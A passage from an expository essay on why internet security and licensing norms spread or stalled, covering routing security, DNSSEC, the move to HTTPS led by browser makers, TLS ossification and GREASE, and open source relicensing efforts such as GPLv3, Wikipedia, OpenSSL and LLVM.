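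Enforcement can have this effect without most networks taking part. Large transit carriers connect thousands of smaller networks, and when a carrier drops a false route, the networks that depend on it never receive that route. Sparkle, one of the biggest carriers, began rejecting invalid routes in February 2026, following Bell Canada and Deutsche Telekom, according to IPinfo's *RPKI Adoption Is Accelerating*. Much of the internet now accepts a neighbor's announcement unless a signed record contradicts the origin, but most operators still rely on trust for the rest of the path.

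### DNSSEC's chain of signatures

The domain name system (DNS) turns names such as example.de into addresses. A computer sends its query to a *resolver*, usually run by its internet provider. The resolver queries a root server to find the .de servers, queries those to find the servers for example.de, and queries those for the address. It then stores the answer for other users. In 1990 a researcher reported that an attacker could plant a false answer in this store. Anyone who looked up that name through the resolver would then go to the wrong address, with no sign of a problem.

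The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards, published a remedy called DNSSEC in January 1997. The owner of example.de signs its records with a private key and publishes the matching public key. Resolvers must verify that the public key is genuine, since an attacker could publish a false one. The operator of .de therefore publishes and signs a fingerprint of example.de's key, and the operators of the root do the same for the key of .de. Resolvers come with a copy of the root's public key, so they can follow the signatures down from the root to the address. If the operator of .de has published no fingerprint for example.de, the resolver treats the name as unsigned. If a fingerprint exists but the signatures fail, the resolver must return an error instead of the address.

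The 1997 design was far from ready. Huston recounts that in an early version, changing the root key would have forced every signed domain below it to change keys too. Engineers fixed this in later versions, but the root was not signed until July 2010. Changing the root key is still delicate because every resolver that checks signatures needs the new one. APNIC's *Rolling the root key* (2026) notes that the key was meant to last about five years, but the first change came only in October 2018. The second took place on 11 October 2026. In *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), Japan's domain registry, JPRS, relayed a report from ICANN, which coordinates the root, that the change had gone as planned but had affected some systems.

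DNSSEC also depends on two kinds of adoption, since domains must be signed and resolvers must validate the signatures. In 2025 about 36 percent of users' lookups went through a validating resolver, but only 7 percent of domains had a complete chain of trust, according to APNIC blog figures that Ramil Mastiyev cites in CircleID's *DNSSEC Doesn’t Need a Better Story*. Often one is in place without the other. CircleID's *DNSSEC in Ghana* reports that about 99 percent of the users measured there can validate signatures, but the national domain, .gh, is unsigned. Pakistan has signed .pk, but an October 2026 scan of 158,561 names under it found only one with a complete chain, according to CircleID's *Pakistan’s .Pk Is Now DNSSEC-Signed, but Only One Domain Validates*.

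DNSSEC protects a lookup only if the name is signed and the user's resolver validates the signature. In APNIC's *Calling time on DNSSEC?* (2024), Huston estimated that this was true of roughly 1 percent of lookups, if signing and validation are independent. About 3.2 percent of the queries to one large public resolver were for signed names, and about a third of users had resolvers that validated.

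### Who pays when an owner signs

A bank that signs its domain has to look after the keys, renew the signatures before they expire, and send the parent domain a new fingerprint whenever it changes its main key. Signing protects about a third of its customers, those whose resolvers validate the signatures, against a fairly rare kind of attack. If the bank makes a mistake, those customers can no longer reach it. The other customers notice no difference in either case.

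The bank also depends on the operators above it. In May 2026 the operator of .de, one of the largest national domains, published faulty signatures. Resolvers that followed the standard had to reject them, which could have made millions of German domains unreachable, according to Cloudflare's *When DNSSEC goes wrong*. On 3 July a failed key change at .al, Albania's domain, cut off government services, banks and media for users whose resolvers checked signatures, according to Cloudflare.

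Operators of resolvers have their own reasons to hesitate to turn on validation. When a large American internet provider first did so, nasa.gov had a faulty key at a time of high public interest in NASA. The provider's customers could not reach the site, while customers of providers that didn't validate could. The provider had to choose between turning validation off and keeping a list of exceptions by hand. Validation also protects users less than it should. In APNIC data from 2019, users' devices queried another resolver after more than a third of failed checks.

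Routing security also divides the work between signers and checkers and lets unsigned entries through, so neither feature can explain why DNSSEC has lagged. One reason is that a lapse does more harm in DNSSEC. If an address holder lets a routing record lapse, its routes go back to unknown and keep working, whereas an expired DNSSEC signature takes a domain offline for everyone who validates. The difference is one of degree, because a routing record with wrong contents also causes harm. Kentik mentions one that disconnected all of North Korea. Another reason is that DNSSEC needs many more signers. CNNIC and a few carriers could cover most of China's addresses within months, but domains have far more owners, and each owner or its hosting company has to maintain keys. Finally, the holder of an address block has few other defenses against a false route, while a website can use HTTPS.

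### Was DNSSEC locked out or rightly refused?

The dispute centers on HTTPS. A website that uses it presents a certificate in which a certificate authority, a company that browsers trust, vouches for the site's key. If a false DNS answer sends a browser to an attacker's machine, that machine cannot prove it is the site, and the browser warns the user. DNSSEC would show only that the address was correct, and its 1997 specification warned that someone could still put an unauthorized machine there. By this reasoning, operators refused DNSSEC because they already had HTTPS, which was more useful.

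Critics add that DNSSEC is a poor fit for DNS, which was built for messages that fit into a single packet. Signatures can make answers too long, which slows lookups or causes them to fail. The security researcher Thomas Ptacek made the general case in a 2015 essay, *Against DNSSEC*. Companies with plenty of engineers seem to agree. As of 2024, according to APNIC, the most heavily used names of Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Apple were all unsigned. Google's public resolver validates other domains' signatures, so unfamiliarity with the technology doesn't explain why Google left its own names unsigned.

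Barbara Jantzen of the DNSSEC nonprofit deSEC replied in October 2026 in CircleID's *Common Beliefs About DNSSEC Put to the Test*, which more than 60 people from the industry endorsed. Jantzen argues that DNSSEC's reputation dates from its troubled early years, and that a much-cited list of outages doesn't show how often signed domains fail relative to how many there are. She is right about the list, but the German and Albanian failures happened in 2026, so the risk is still current. Mastiyev instead attributes slow adoption to DNSSEC still being harder to turn on and keep on than it should be.

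The best argument that DNSSEC was locked out concerns DANE, a standard engineers published in 2012 that lets a domain's owner put the site's key directly into the DNS, where DNSSEC protects it. Browsers would then need to trust the root key and the chain below it instead of certificate authorities. Any certificate authority can issue a certificate for any domain, so a single corrupt one endangers every site. Huston thinks DANE might have eclipsed the certificate system if someone had proposed it in the mid-1990s. By the time engineers refined it in 2021, browsers and websites had invested so much in certificates that switching seemed too expensive. Huston also suggests that the authorities and browser makers had a cartel's reasons to resist, but he infers this from their interests and doesn't document it.

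Before 2010 operators were right to refuse DNSSEC, because they could not have completed the chain of trust. Since then, the case for lock-in has been fairly strong for DANE and weak for DNSSEC alone. If people were choosing web security from scratch, they would still choose HTTPS over DNSSEC alone, because HTTPS authenticates the site itself and encrypts the traffic. They could plausibly choose DNSSEC with DANE over HTTPS, though that would concentrate trust in one root.

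DNSSEC could still make certificates safer. A certificate authority often tests whether an applicant controls a domain by asking for a token in its DNS records, so an attacker who can falsify that lookup may obtain a genuine certificate. Signing the domain prevents this if the authority validates the signatures. Many operators find it a close call whether that benefit is worth the risk of an outage, and they have decided differently. In 2020, according to APNIC, validation was widespread in Sweden, Norway, Denmark, Finland and Iceland but averaged 30 percent across Europe, even though users in all these countries had much the same devices and applications.

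## Web encryption: a late change led by browser makers

The web also began without protection, but it has changed far more than the domain name system has. Netscape, which made an early browser, introduced HTTPS in 1994, mainly to protect card payments and passwords. In 2015, browsers still loaded 55 to 70 percent of pages over plain HTTP, which has no encryption (Aas, Barnes and colleagues, *Let's Encrypt*, 2019). About five years later, Chrome was loading 95 to 99 percent of pages over HTTPS (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, *HTTPS by default*, 2025).

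### What plain HTTP exposed and what a certificate cost

A page sent over HTTP crosses several networks, and the operator of any of them can read or alter it. Governments used this access for surveillance and censorship, according to Aas and colleagues, while some internet providers built profiles of their customers and inserted advertisements into pages. Some network devices inserted malicious code. HTTPS encrypts the page and exposes any change made in transit. Felt, Barnes and colleagues note in *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web* that an eavesdropper can still see roughly how much data passes and often the name of the site.

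A website's owner needs a certificate to offer HTTPS. In 2015 the five largest certificate authorities charged an average of $178 a year for a single domain, and $766 for a certificate that also covered its subdomains. The owner had to generate a key, prove control of the domain, sometimes wait days for the certificate, and then install it, which often took more than an hour. The owner had to repeat the process when the certificate expired. Aas and colleagues cite a 2013 study in which only 45 percent of certificates were correctly configured, and owners let about 20 percent lapse. One authority, StartCom, gave certificates away for noncommercial use but charged for revoking them. That became a problem when Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software, forced many sites to revoke theirs.

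A site owner who set up HTTPS could protect visitors immediately, because browsers already supported it. The site could also keep answering HTTP requests and redirect them to the encrypted version, so owners didn't have to wait for enough other sites to switch. But the owner paid for the certificate, while visitors got most of the benefit.

### A norm for people who write protocols

Engineers at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) had agreed on strong security long before most websites used it. At an April 1995 meeting in Danvers, Massachusetts, the IETF's leaders asked members whether its standards should support "export grade" encryption, which was deliberately weak. Members overwhelmingly agreed to use the best security available, regardless of national policies. In *Strong Security Requirements for Internet Engineering Task Force Standard Protocols*, Schiller (2002) recorded this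 decision and described how members had since extended it to mean that all IETF protocols should operate securely. Some designers objected that their protocols would run only on protected private networks. Schiller replied that such protocols tend to end up on the open internet, and that by the time anyone notices, it is too late to fix them.

The norm required people who design protocols and write software for them to include strong security, but whoever ran the software could turn it off. Schiller defended this choice, arguing that security can slow a system down and that some private networks don't need it. A company could therefore run software that fully met the norm and still send every page unencrypted.

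A second decision concerned wiretapping. Telephone companies had long built interception features into their equipment, often because the law required it, and in the late 1990s engineers working on internet telephony asked whether the IETF should include such features in its standards. Nearly 500 people joined a mailing list to discuss the question, and 29 spoke at a meeting in Washington. In a show of hands, few people supported the features and many opposed them, but a sizable part abstained. The IETF (2000) then announced in *IETF Policy on Wiretapping* that it would not consider wiretapping requirements when writing its standards. It took no position on whether wiretapping is wrong, but argued that national laws differ and that an interception feature makes a system more complex and less secure even when nobody uses it.

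Companies still built the features after the refusal, and the policy encouraged them to publish their designs so that others could look for flaws. In October 2004 Cisco published its architecture for lawful interception as an informational memo, with a note from the IETF explaining that such designs belong to individual vendors. Fred Baker, who wrote the memo with two others, had chaired the IETF when it adopted the policy.

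The third decision came after June 2013, when documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, began to reveal mass surveillance of internet traffic. IETF members discussed the subject that November, which led to Farrell and Tschofenig's *Pervasive Monitoring Is an Attack* (2014). It commits the IETF to designing protocols that make such surveillance more expensive or infeasible, and requires designers to be able to explain, if asked, how they have considered the threat. It uses "attack" in a technical sense that covers any monitoring on this scale, whatever the motive, because a protocol cannot keep out criminals while admitting well-meaning governments. Farrell and Tschofenig also acknowledge that the IETF does not control whether anyone deploys its protocols, and call on the wider internet community to act.

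By 2014, protocol writers had held a norm of strong security for 19 years and had extended it to protection against mass surveillance, but most web pages were still sent unencrypted.

### Four pressures on website owners

Website owners then came under pressure from several directions within a few years.

| Date | What changed | Measured use of HTTPS |
|---|---|---|
| June 2013 | The surveillance disclosures begin | About 20% of web traffic on one link in Japan, January 2014 |
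| December 2015 | Let's Encrypt opens to the public; Chrome stops giving HTTP pages access to cameras and microphones | 30–45% of page loads in Chrome, 2015 |
| Early 2017 | Chrome and Firefox warn about passwords on HTTP pages | About 40% of traffic on the same Japanese link, January 2017 |
| July 2018 | Chrome labels every HTTP page "Not secure" | 72–95% of page loads in Chrome, 2019 |
| October 2026 | Chrome asks all users before opening a public HTTP site | Nearly 97% to over 99% of page loads from public sites in Chrome, 2025 |

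The ranges reflect differences between operating systems. Traffic and page loads are also different measures, since one video can contain as much data as thousands of pages.

These figures don't show the effect of each change separately. The changes overlapped, and some people worked on several of them. Richard Barnes, for example, helped write the software behind Let's Encrypt while working at Mozilla, the maker of Firefox. In *Intent to deprecate* (April 2015), he proposed that Firefox phase out unencrypted HTTP.

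The effect of the 2013 disclosures is the hardest to assess. Felt and colleagues report that many large websites switched to HTTPS after surveillance and tampering became public, and the share of encrypted traffic on the Japanese link doubled in three years. But adoption was already growing between 2012 and 2013, when the number of the million most popular sites that served certificates rose by 23 percent. The disclosures had a clearer effect on what engineers were willing to propose. Barnes justified the Firefox plan by citing recent calls for universal encryption from the IETF, two other internet bodies and the US government.

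### Free certificates and the sites that used them

In 2012, a group at Mozilla and another at the University of Michigan and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights organization, were separately planning automated certificate authorities. They began working together in May 2013 and founded a nonprofit, the Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), to run Let's Encrypt.

Let's Encrypt replaced the manual work with an exchange between two programs. A program on the website's server requests a certificate for a domain. Let's Encrypt replies with a challenge that only someone who controls the domain should be able to meet, usually placing a given file on the site. It then checks for the file and issues the certificate. Automation made each certificate cheap enough to give away. Certificates last only 90 days, partly to push owners to automate renewal.

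By January 2019 Let's Encrypt had more valid certificates in use than all other authorities combined. Hosting companies accounted for much of its growth because they could switch on HTTPS for customers who had never thought about it. One hosting group, Unified Layer, held 27 percent of the publicly reachable names in Let's Encrypt certificates. The share of the million most popular sites that supported HTTPS rose from 30 to 40 percent between April 2016 and February 2017. Felt and colleagues attribute the growth among less popular sites to Let's Encrypt and to publishing platforms such as Squarespace.

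Let's Encrypt's effect on what people viewed is less certain. In 2019 its certificates protected only 3.6 percent of the new secure connections made by people testing Firefox, because the most popular sites mostly used other authorities. The share of page loads over HTTPS had roughly doubled by then. Connections and page loads are different measures, but the gap is large enough that much of the rise in encrypted browsing must have come from sites that got their certificates elsewhere. The free certificates also didn't force prices down, since the five largest authorities charged at least as much in 2019 as in 2015.

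The larger effect of free certificates may have been to let browser makers demand HTTPS. Without them, a browser that penalized HTTP sites would in effect have forced every hobbyist and small charity to pay a yearly fee to stay on the web.

### Features reserved for HTTPS

Browsers give websites access to a visitor's camera, microphone and location. In Chromium's *Prefer Secure Origins For Powerful New Features*, Chrome's security team proposed that browser makers offer powerful new features only to sites with a secure connection. The team later applied this principle to features that HTTP pages already used. According to the SSL Store's *All “Secure Contexts” Only Features In Chrome*, HTTP pages lost access to the camera and microphone in about December 2015, and to location in about April 2016.

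In each case Chrome's engineers waited to remove a feature from insecure pages until few people would notice. Those pages accounted for only about 4 percent of camera and microphone use and about 6 percent of location use at the time of removal, according to the proposal, *Intent to Remove* (2015). Apple's browser engine soon dropped location access for HTTP pages as well. Firefox's engineers discussed doing the same in Mozilla's *Disable Geolocation on non-secure origins*, but in their data HTTP pages made 57 percent of the one-time requests for a user's position. Their figure counts requests, and one page can make many, but the difference shows how much a claim that "almost nobody uses this" can depend on the choice of measure.

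In January 2018 Mozilla went further. Mozilla's *Secure Contexts Everywhere* restricted every new feature visible to websites, however minor, to secure connections.

Such restrictions mostly affect sites that want to do something new, which tend to be large and well staffed. Among 100 top sites outside Google, the share that used HTTPS by default rose from 24 to 44 percent in the year to February 2017. Felt and colleagues, several of whom worked for browser makers, credit public demand and the wish to use the new features. They did not test this interpretation, but it fits the timing. A static page with a club's opening hours needs no such features, so the restrictions gave its owner no reason to adopt HTTPS.

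### From a label to a permission prompt

Browser warnings also apply to these simpler sites. In early 2017 Chrome and Firefox began warning users before they entered a password or card number on an HTTP page, and in July 2018 Chrome put the words "Not secure" beside the address of every HTTP page. This reversed the older convention of marking encrypted sites as safe. Aas and colleagues point out that users could mistake the old mark for approval of a site's content, even though fraudulent sites can also get certificates.

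*Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026) describes the limits of labeling HTTP pages. Many users don't notice the label, and it appears only after the browser has connected and exposed the user's data. Some sites use HTTP only to redirect visitors to an HTTPS page, so the label never appears, yet a single HTTP connection is enough for an attacker to send the visitor somewhere else.

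HTTPS adoption in Chrome grew little after about 2020. Thompson and colleagues concluded that without further action the remaining risk would persist indefinitely. Most of the remaining HTTP traffic went to private sites, such as the settings page of a home router. These can't easily get certificates, because addresses like 192.168.0.1 refer to different devices on different networks. Excluding private sites, the share of page loads over HTTPS in 2025 was nearly 97 percent on Linux, 98 percent on Windows and over 99 percent on Android and Mac. Adoption looks less complete in Firefox data. ISRG (2025) puts the worldwide share at around 80 percent, where it has stayed for years, and suspects that private sites account for much of the rest.

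Chrome now asks for permission before it opens a public site over HTTP. Google turned this prompt on in April 2026 for more than a billion users who had chosen extra protection, and by 21 October for everyone. Users can continue to the site or turn the setting off. *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Chrome asks again about a site only if the user has not visited it for two weeks, and that it exempts private sites by default. Nearly 95 percent of desktop users see no warning in a given week. According to Google, no other browser had yet made such a prompt the default for all users.

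If Chrome had introduced the same prompt in 2015, when most sites still lacked HTTPS, users would have seen it on their first visit to most sites, and many might have switched browsers or learned to click through it. Browser makers could impose the stronger penalties only because milder ones and free certificates had already moved most sites to HTTPS.

### Equipment that breaks on anything unfamiliar

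Encryption protocols need revision as researchers find flaws in them, but the revised versions have to pass through equipment that belongs to neither the browser maker nor the website. Firewalls, filters and other devices between the two inspect traffic, and many discard whatever they don't recognize. Engineers call the result *ossification*, because the protocol hardens into the forms that existing equipment expects.

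APNIC's *Ossification and the Internet* (2025) describes how the boxes that let a household share one internet address drop packets that don't use TCP or UDP, the two established methods of carrying data. When engineers designed a faster method called QUIC, they had to send it inside UDP packets, although it could otherwise have been a separate method. The domain name system has a similar problem. Apple's Safari browser began sending a new type of query to find out whether a website supports QUIC, and about half of Safari's users seem never to get an answer.

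TLS, the protocol that encrypts HTTPS traffic, had the same problem. A browser opens a connection by sending the newest version of TLS it supports, and a server that supports only an older version is supposed to reply with that one. Some servers instead closed the connection when they received a higher version number. Nobody noticed the fault while no higher number was in use.

The designers of TLS 1.3, which the IETF published in August 2018, worked around this by making the new protocol look like TLS 1.2. The browser's first message still gives the number for TLS 1.2 in the old version field, and lists the versions it really supports in an extension, an optional part of the message that older servers skip. Trials in browsers then showed that some devices in the middle still broke connections because the rest of the exchange looked unfamiliar. The designers therefore put back parts of the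 older protocol that no longer do anything. The server copies back a session number, and both sides can send a message that used to announce the start of encryption. The exchange then looks to a device in the middle like two computers resuming an earlier TLS 1.2 session. TLS 1.3 also encrypts more of the exchange, including the server's certificate, which leaves such devices less to inspect and depend on.

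The disguise got the new version through but did not stop the next extension from failing in the same way. To prevent such failures, David Benjamin at Google proposed GREASE, short for Generate Random Extensions And Sustain Extensibility. The IETF reserved a set of values that will never have a meaning, such as 2A2A in hexadecimal. Chrome picks some at random and includes them in its lists of supported encryption methods and extensions. A correctly written server ignores them, but a faulty one fails at once, usually while its developer is still testing it with Chrome, so the developer fixes the fault before thousands of customers depend on the server.

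The TLS standard had long required servers to ignore values they didn't know, but developers could break this rule without consequence until browsers began sending such values. This practice, called GREASE, got developers to follow the rule. However, it protects only the parts of the protocol where browsers send random values, and a careless developer could still write a server that ignores the values reserved for GREASE but rejects real new ones. It also depends on the browser being too popular for server owners to ignore. If a little-known browser sent meaningless values and a server failed, the server's owner would blame the browser.

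### The power of browser makers

The few companies that make the most popular browsers can set conditions for the whole web. Let's Encrypt needed their acceptance, because a certificate is useless unless browsers trust its issuer. ISRG, which runs Let's Encrypt, says it could not have launched without IdenTrust, an established certificate authority that vouched for its certificates.

A decision from December 2026 shows how quickly browser makers can now act. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announced that from 15 March 2027 Chrome will no longer trust certificate authority keys of a common type, ECDSA P-256. Visitors to sites that depend on such a key will see a full-page warning. Google's reason is that the web must move faster to encryption that can withstand quantum computers. The company had contacted the affected authorities, but website owners had no vote on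 the change and got a little over three months' notice.

People objected to this power when Mozilla announced its plan in 2015. A commenter on *Mozilla* (2015), a report on the Linux news site LWN, asked why a company's public newsletters needed encryption. Mill, in *We're Deprecating HTTP And It's Going To Be Okay*, defended the plan but quoted the criticism he considered most sincere, in which Ben Klemens called it "the real end of the DIY era". Anyone with a computer could once publish a page without asking permission. Under the new norm, a publisher needs a certificate from an organization that browser makers approve, and must keep renewing it. Browsers may therefore show a warning for an old, unmaintained site even if it contains nothing secret.

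Encryption also stops others from changing a page, which is a good answer to the LWN reader for public pages in general. Without it, a provider can insert advertisements or malicious code into a public newsletter as easily as into a bank statement, and this harms the visitor, who has no say in how the site is run. But protecting visitors from tampering doesn't address Klemens's concern about who decides.

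Defenders can say that nobody else could have acted. The IETF had the norm but could not enforce it on websites, and governments have authority over only some sites. A White House policy did move most of the US executive branch's domains to HTTPS, and 18F (2017), a federal technology office, found that the government had overtaken the private sector. Browser makers also have a reason for restraint, since users may leave a browser that blocks the sites they want. That check worked well while HTTP was common and a hasty ban would have broken much of the web. It is weaker now because so few sites still use HTTP that a browser maker would lose few users by blocking them.

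## Open source licenses: changing a text that many people own

The maintainers of an open source project often can't change its license, because each contributor owns part of the code and can refuse. By contrast, browser makers could push millions of websites onto HTTPS without asking the owners.

### Why each contributor can refuse

Programmers or their employers own the copyright in the code they write, and normally keep it when they contribute to an open source project. The project's license gives everyone else, including the project's leaders, permission to use that code on stated terms. If the leaders want terms that the old license doesn't allow, they need permission from every copyright holder whose code is still in the program. They can avoid this by having contributors assign their copyright to one owner. The Free Software Foundation (FSF), which Stallman founded and which publishes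 the GNU General Public License (GPL), long required this for its main programs, but the Linux project never has.

Suppose a project can find every copyright holder and each agrees to a new license with probability 0.99, independently of the others. With 100 holders, the chance that all agree is 0.99^100, or about 0.37. With 1,000 holders, it is about one in 23,000. For an even chance with 1,000 holders, each would have to agree with probability 0.9993. Real answers aren't independent, because one company may own the work of dozens of employees and decide for all of it. Some holders will also have died, and in the United States their heirs keep the copyright for 70 years after the death.

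This arithmetic applies only if the project has to keep the code of those who refuse. If it can delete or rewrite that code, a refusal creates some work but doesn't block the change. With 1,000 copyright holders who each agree with probability 0.99, the project would have to replace the code of about ten people.

### The third version of the GPL and Linux's refusal

Stallman anticipated part of the problem when he wrote the GPL in 1989. In the GNU Project's *For Clarity's Sake, Please Don't Say “Licensed under GNU GPL 2”!*, he recalls that no free license he knew of had a systematic way to move already released programs to a future version of the license. He let each developer choose, in a notice at the top of a source file, whether to offer the code under version 1 only or under version 1 "or any later version".

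The second option is a revision clause. Developers who choose it agree in advance to future terms and trust the FSF to write them. Siewicz (2024), in *Can a license protect against future threats to computer user freedom?*, an article for the FSF, describes three limits on that trust: new versions must be "similar in spirit" to the old, 66 percent of the FSF's directors must vote for them, and users can always keep the earlier terms. The first limit is the least certain, since Siewicz says only that lawyers could argue that the permission does not cover a version that abandons the spirit of the GPL.

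The FSF published version 2 of the GPL in 1991 and version 3 on 29 June 2007, after four drafts and a year and a half of public consultation. One target of version 3 was tivoization, named after the TiVo video recorder. A manufacturer publishes the source code of the GPL software in its device, but builds the hardware so that it will not run a version the owner has modified. Version 3 requires the manufacturer to supply whatever the owner needs to install modified software, including any cryptographic keys required. It also restricts the use of patents against other users.

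Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux kernel, had released it under version 2 of the GPL without the "or any later version" notice. In a January 2006 email to other kernel developers, *Re: GPL V3 and Linux - Dead Copyright Holders* (Torvalds, 2006), he called it "insane" to require people to hand over their private signing keys and refused to convert any of his own code to version 3. That September, ten kernel maintainers rejected the second draft of version 3 in a joint statement, *The Dangers and Problems with GPLv3* (Bottomley, Chehab and colleagues, 2006). They had found no flaw in version 2 serious enough to justify replacing it, and they expected the draft's patent terms to scare off companies. They also objected on principle to any license that restricts the end use of a program.

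The FSF replied to such criticism in the GNU Project's *A Quick Guide to GPLv3*. It said that a manufacturer must disclose a key only when the device's owner needs it to modify the GPL software on that device, and that the right to modify a program is of little use if no computer will run the modified version. Both sides were defending freedom of use, the maintainers for the companies that build products with Linux and the FSF for the people who buy those products.

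Linux therefore stayed on version 2 partly because of lock-in and partly because Torvalds and the ten maintainers preferred it. In a later email, Torvalds wrote that nobody could move the kernel to version 3 "without tons of work", and that anyone who wanted to would have to prove their right to do it, while keeping the old license was always safe. But he and the maintainers would probably have chosen version 2 again in 2006 anyway. The veto matters more for developers who joined later, because even a large majority of them could not adopt version 3 today without finding the copyright holders of decades of old code.

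Refusal also caused problems for other projects. Each version of the GPL requires a combined program to carry that same version, so a developer can't merge version-2-only code with version-3-only code. Linux distributors went on shipping a version 2 kernel beside version 3 tools, because the copyleft condition does not reach separate programs that merely share a disk. Bottomley and colleagues had been too pessimistic in predicting "Balkanisation", in which distributors would have to maintain separate copies of many packages. The incompatibility instead hurts developers who want to copy code from one program into another. Stallman now thinks that letting developers choose whether to allow later versions created needless complexity. The Mozilla Public License, by contrast, gave every user the right to move to later versions.

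### Wikipedia's nine-month window

Wikipedia's volunteers originally published under the GNU Free Documentation License (GFDL), which the FSF had designed for software manuals. Many other projects used CC BY-SA, a copyleft license from the nonprofit Creative Commons. The licenses had similar aims, but WIPO's *Wikimedia Licensing Policy Change* (2009) points out that they were not interchangeable, so an editor could not simply move text between the two kinds of project. Late in 2007 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, asked the FSF for a way to switch.

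Contributors had released their text under GFDL version 1.2 "or any later version", so the FSF could permit relicensing by publishing a later version. It did so on 3 November 2008 with version 1.3, which let public wikis move their material to CC BY-SA until 1 August 2009. The GNU Project's *GFDL v1.3 FAQ* explains why the license set two deadlines. Material first published elsewhere qualified only if someone had added it to a wiki before 1 November 2008. That date had already passed when the FSF announced it, so nobody could copy a GFDL manual into a wiki just to change its license. The August deadline kept the one-time exception from becoming a general right to switch licenses.

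Wikimedia then polled its editors. Creative Commons' *Wikipedia community votes 75% in favor of CC BY-SA* (2009) reports 13,242 in favor, 1,829 against and 2,391 without an opinion. The foundation's board approved the change about a year and a half after the first request. If Wikimedia had needed unanimous consent, it would have had to find and remove all text written by those 1,829 opponents and by every contributor it could not reach.

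The contributors who voted no could fairly complain that they had agreed to future versions of an FSF license, but their text ended up under a license written by a different organization. The FSF can answer that CC BY-SA is also copyleft and therefore similar in spirit. But contributors who agree to future versions of a license give its steward real power before they know how the steward will use it.

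### OpenSSL and LLVM

Two large projects had no such clause and had to ask people one by one. OpenSSL, an encryption library, had a custom license dating from the 1990s. Its developers wanted to replace it with the widely used Apache License 2.0 so that others could combine OpenSSL with their own programs more easily. They began requiring agreements from new contributors in the fall of 2015. In March 2017, as OpenSSL's *Licensing Update* (2017) announced, they set out to contact everyone else. They estimated that nearly 400 people had made more than 31,000 *commits*, or recorded changes. Their estimate of the number of people was low, since over 600 had replied a year later.

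An early dispute concerned contributors who didn't reply. Marcus's *License change agreement* quotes an objector who argued on the project's mailing list that silence does not count as consent in any jurisdiction they knew of. The developers kept looking for the missing contributors.

By June 2017 about 40 percent of OpenSSL's contributors had answered the request to change the license, and fewer than a dozen had refused. *Removing some code* (2017) describes what the developers did about the refusals. The objectors' names appeared in 86 commits. Half were copies made for older releases or obvious false matches, which left 43 to read closely. Sixteen changed settings that the team had since rewritten, nine only mentioned the person, seven were too trivial for copyright, and one was another false match. The developers deleted the code from the remaining ten and invited others to write replacements.

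OpenSSL's *Seeking Last Group of Contributors* (2018) reports that more than 98 percent of the contributors who had answered by March 2018 agreed to the license change, and that only 59 of more than 32,300 commits still lacked a reply. But if 600 people each agree with probability 0.98, the chance that all of them agree is about one in 180,000. OpenSSL succeeded because its developers could do without the objectors' code. They had hoped to finish in time for a May 2018 release, but the new license arrived only with version 3.0, which OpenSSL released in test form three years later (OpenSSL, 2021).

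LLVM, a set of tools for building compilers, has taken longer. Some companies could not contribute because its old patent terms seemed to demand too much, and developers could not easily move code between parts of the project under different licenses. They chose a new license, Apache 2.0 with an exception, between about 2015 and 2017. The LLVM Project's *LLVM relicensing update & call for help* (2021) counts about 2,800 people or email addresses behind the roughly 32 million lines of old code, and about 220 companies and other organizations that might own some of it. The leaders contacted the biggest contributors first and had covered 94 percent of the lines after two and a half years.

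The rest was harder because many people had each written a little of it. In May 2022 the LLVM Foundation decided to assume that contributions of ten lines or fewer have no copyright. By August the uncovered share had fallen to 2 percent, still about 640,000 lines, and the project was looking for 421 individuals and 122 organizations, according to the LLVM Project's *August 2022 LLVM relicensing update & further suggestions for help* (2022). Other projects use the same ten-line rule, but it is a convention, and a court might set a different threshold.

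For more than five years, LLVM required new contributors to accept both the old license and the new one. This kept out useful code that other projects offered only under the new license, so the foundation dropped the old license for new contributions from June 2024, as Beyls explained in *Relicensing next step*. In July 2026 the project's policy still described the relicensing as under way.

In the same policy, the LLVM Project calls the high burden of relicensing good for the project, because contributors need not fear that someone will later use their code in a way they disagree with. A company is more willing to give code to a project it shares with competitors if none of them can change the terms afterwards, so lock-in is part of what such contributors want.

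### The Open Source Definition

Projects can change licenses without changing what the community means by open source. That meaning is a separate norm, which dates from 1998, when Bruce Perens and Eric Raymond founded the Open Source Initiative (OSI). Perens adapted its Open Source Definition from guidelines he had drafted for Debian, a Linux distribution run by volunteers. A license must meet the definition's ten criteria. The GPL does, and so do permissive licenses such as Apache and MIT, which let others build closed products from the code.

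One of the criteria forbids licenses from excluding any field of endeavor, such as business or genetic research. The founders wanted companies to join in, and a ban on commercial use would have kept them out. They also wanted to keep political disputes out of licenses. Perens wrote in 1999 that both an abortion clinic and an anti-abortion group must be free to use the same program. Such restrictions would also be impractical because they accumulate. A distributor combines thousands of programs, and if the author of each could ban one use, the distributor's customers would have to obey every ban. The kernel maintainers made much the same argument in 2006, when they objected that the GPL draft allowed authors to add their own restrictions.

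OSI cannot stop a company from using the words "open source", because it failed to obtain a trademark on them in 1999. It reviews licenses in public, publishes a list of those it approves, and objects when companies use the term for software under other licenses. The list matters because many corporate legal departments, governments and Linux distributors rely on it. Courts have played a small part. In 2022 a US appeals court upheld an order that stopped a company from advertising a version of the Neo4j database as "free and open source", because Neo4j's license for that code restricted commercial use.

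### Companies that left, and the forks that followed

Starting in 2018, several companies that controlled popular programs decided that cloud providers were earning money from those programs without contributing enough. The companies could change the licenses without asking every contributor. Some had contributor agreements that allowed it, while Redis had used a permissive license, which lets anyone release a new version under stricter terms.

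| Company and program | Change to a restricted license | Main fork | Return to an open license |
|---|---|---|---|
| MongoDB | October 2018 | None of similar size | None by early 2025 |
| Elastic (Elasticsearch) | January 2021 | OpenSearch, 2021 | August 2024 |
| HashiCorp (Terraform) | August 2023 | OpenTofu, 2023 | None by early 2025 |
| Redis | March 2024 | Valkey, 2024 | May 2025 |

MongoDB wrote the Server Side Public License, which Elastic and Redis later offered as one of their options. It requires anyone who sells the program as a service to publish the source code of almost everything they use to run that service. MongoDB asked OSI to approve the license but withdrew the request in 2019 after reviewers objected that the license singled out one kind of business. HashiCorp chose a license that forbids using its code in competing products, but each release becomes open source after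 four years.

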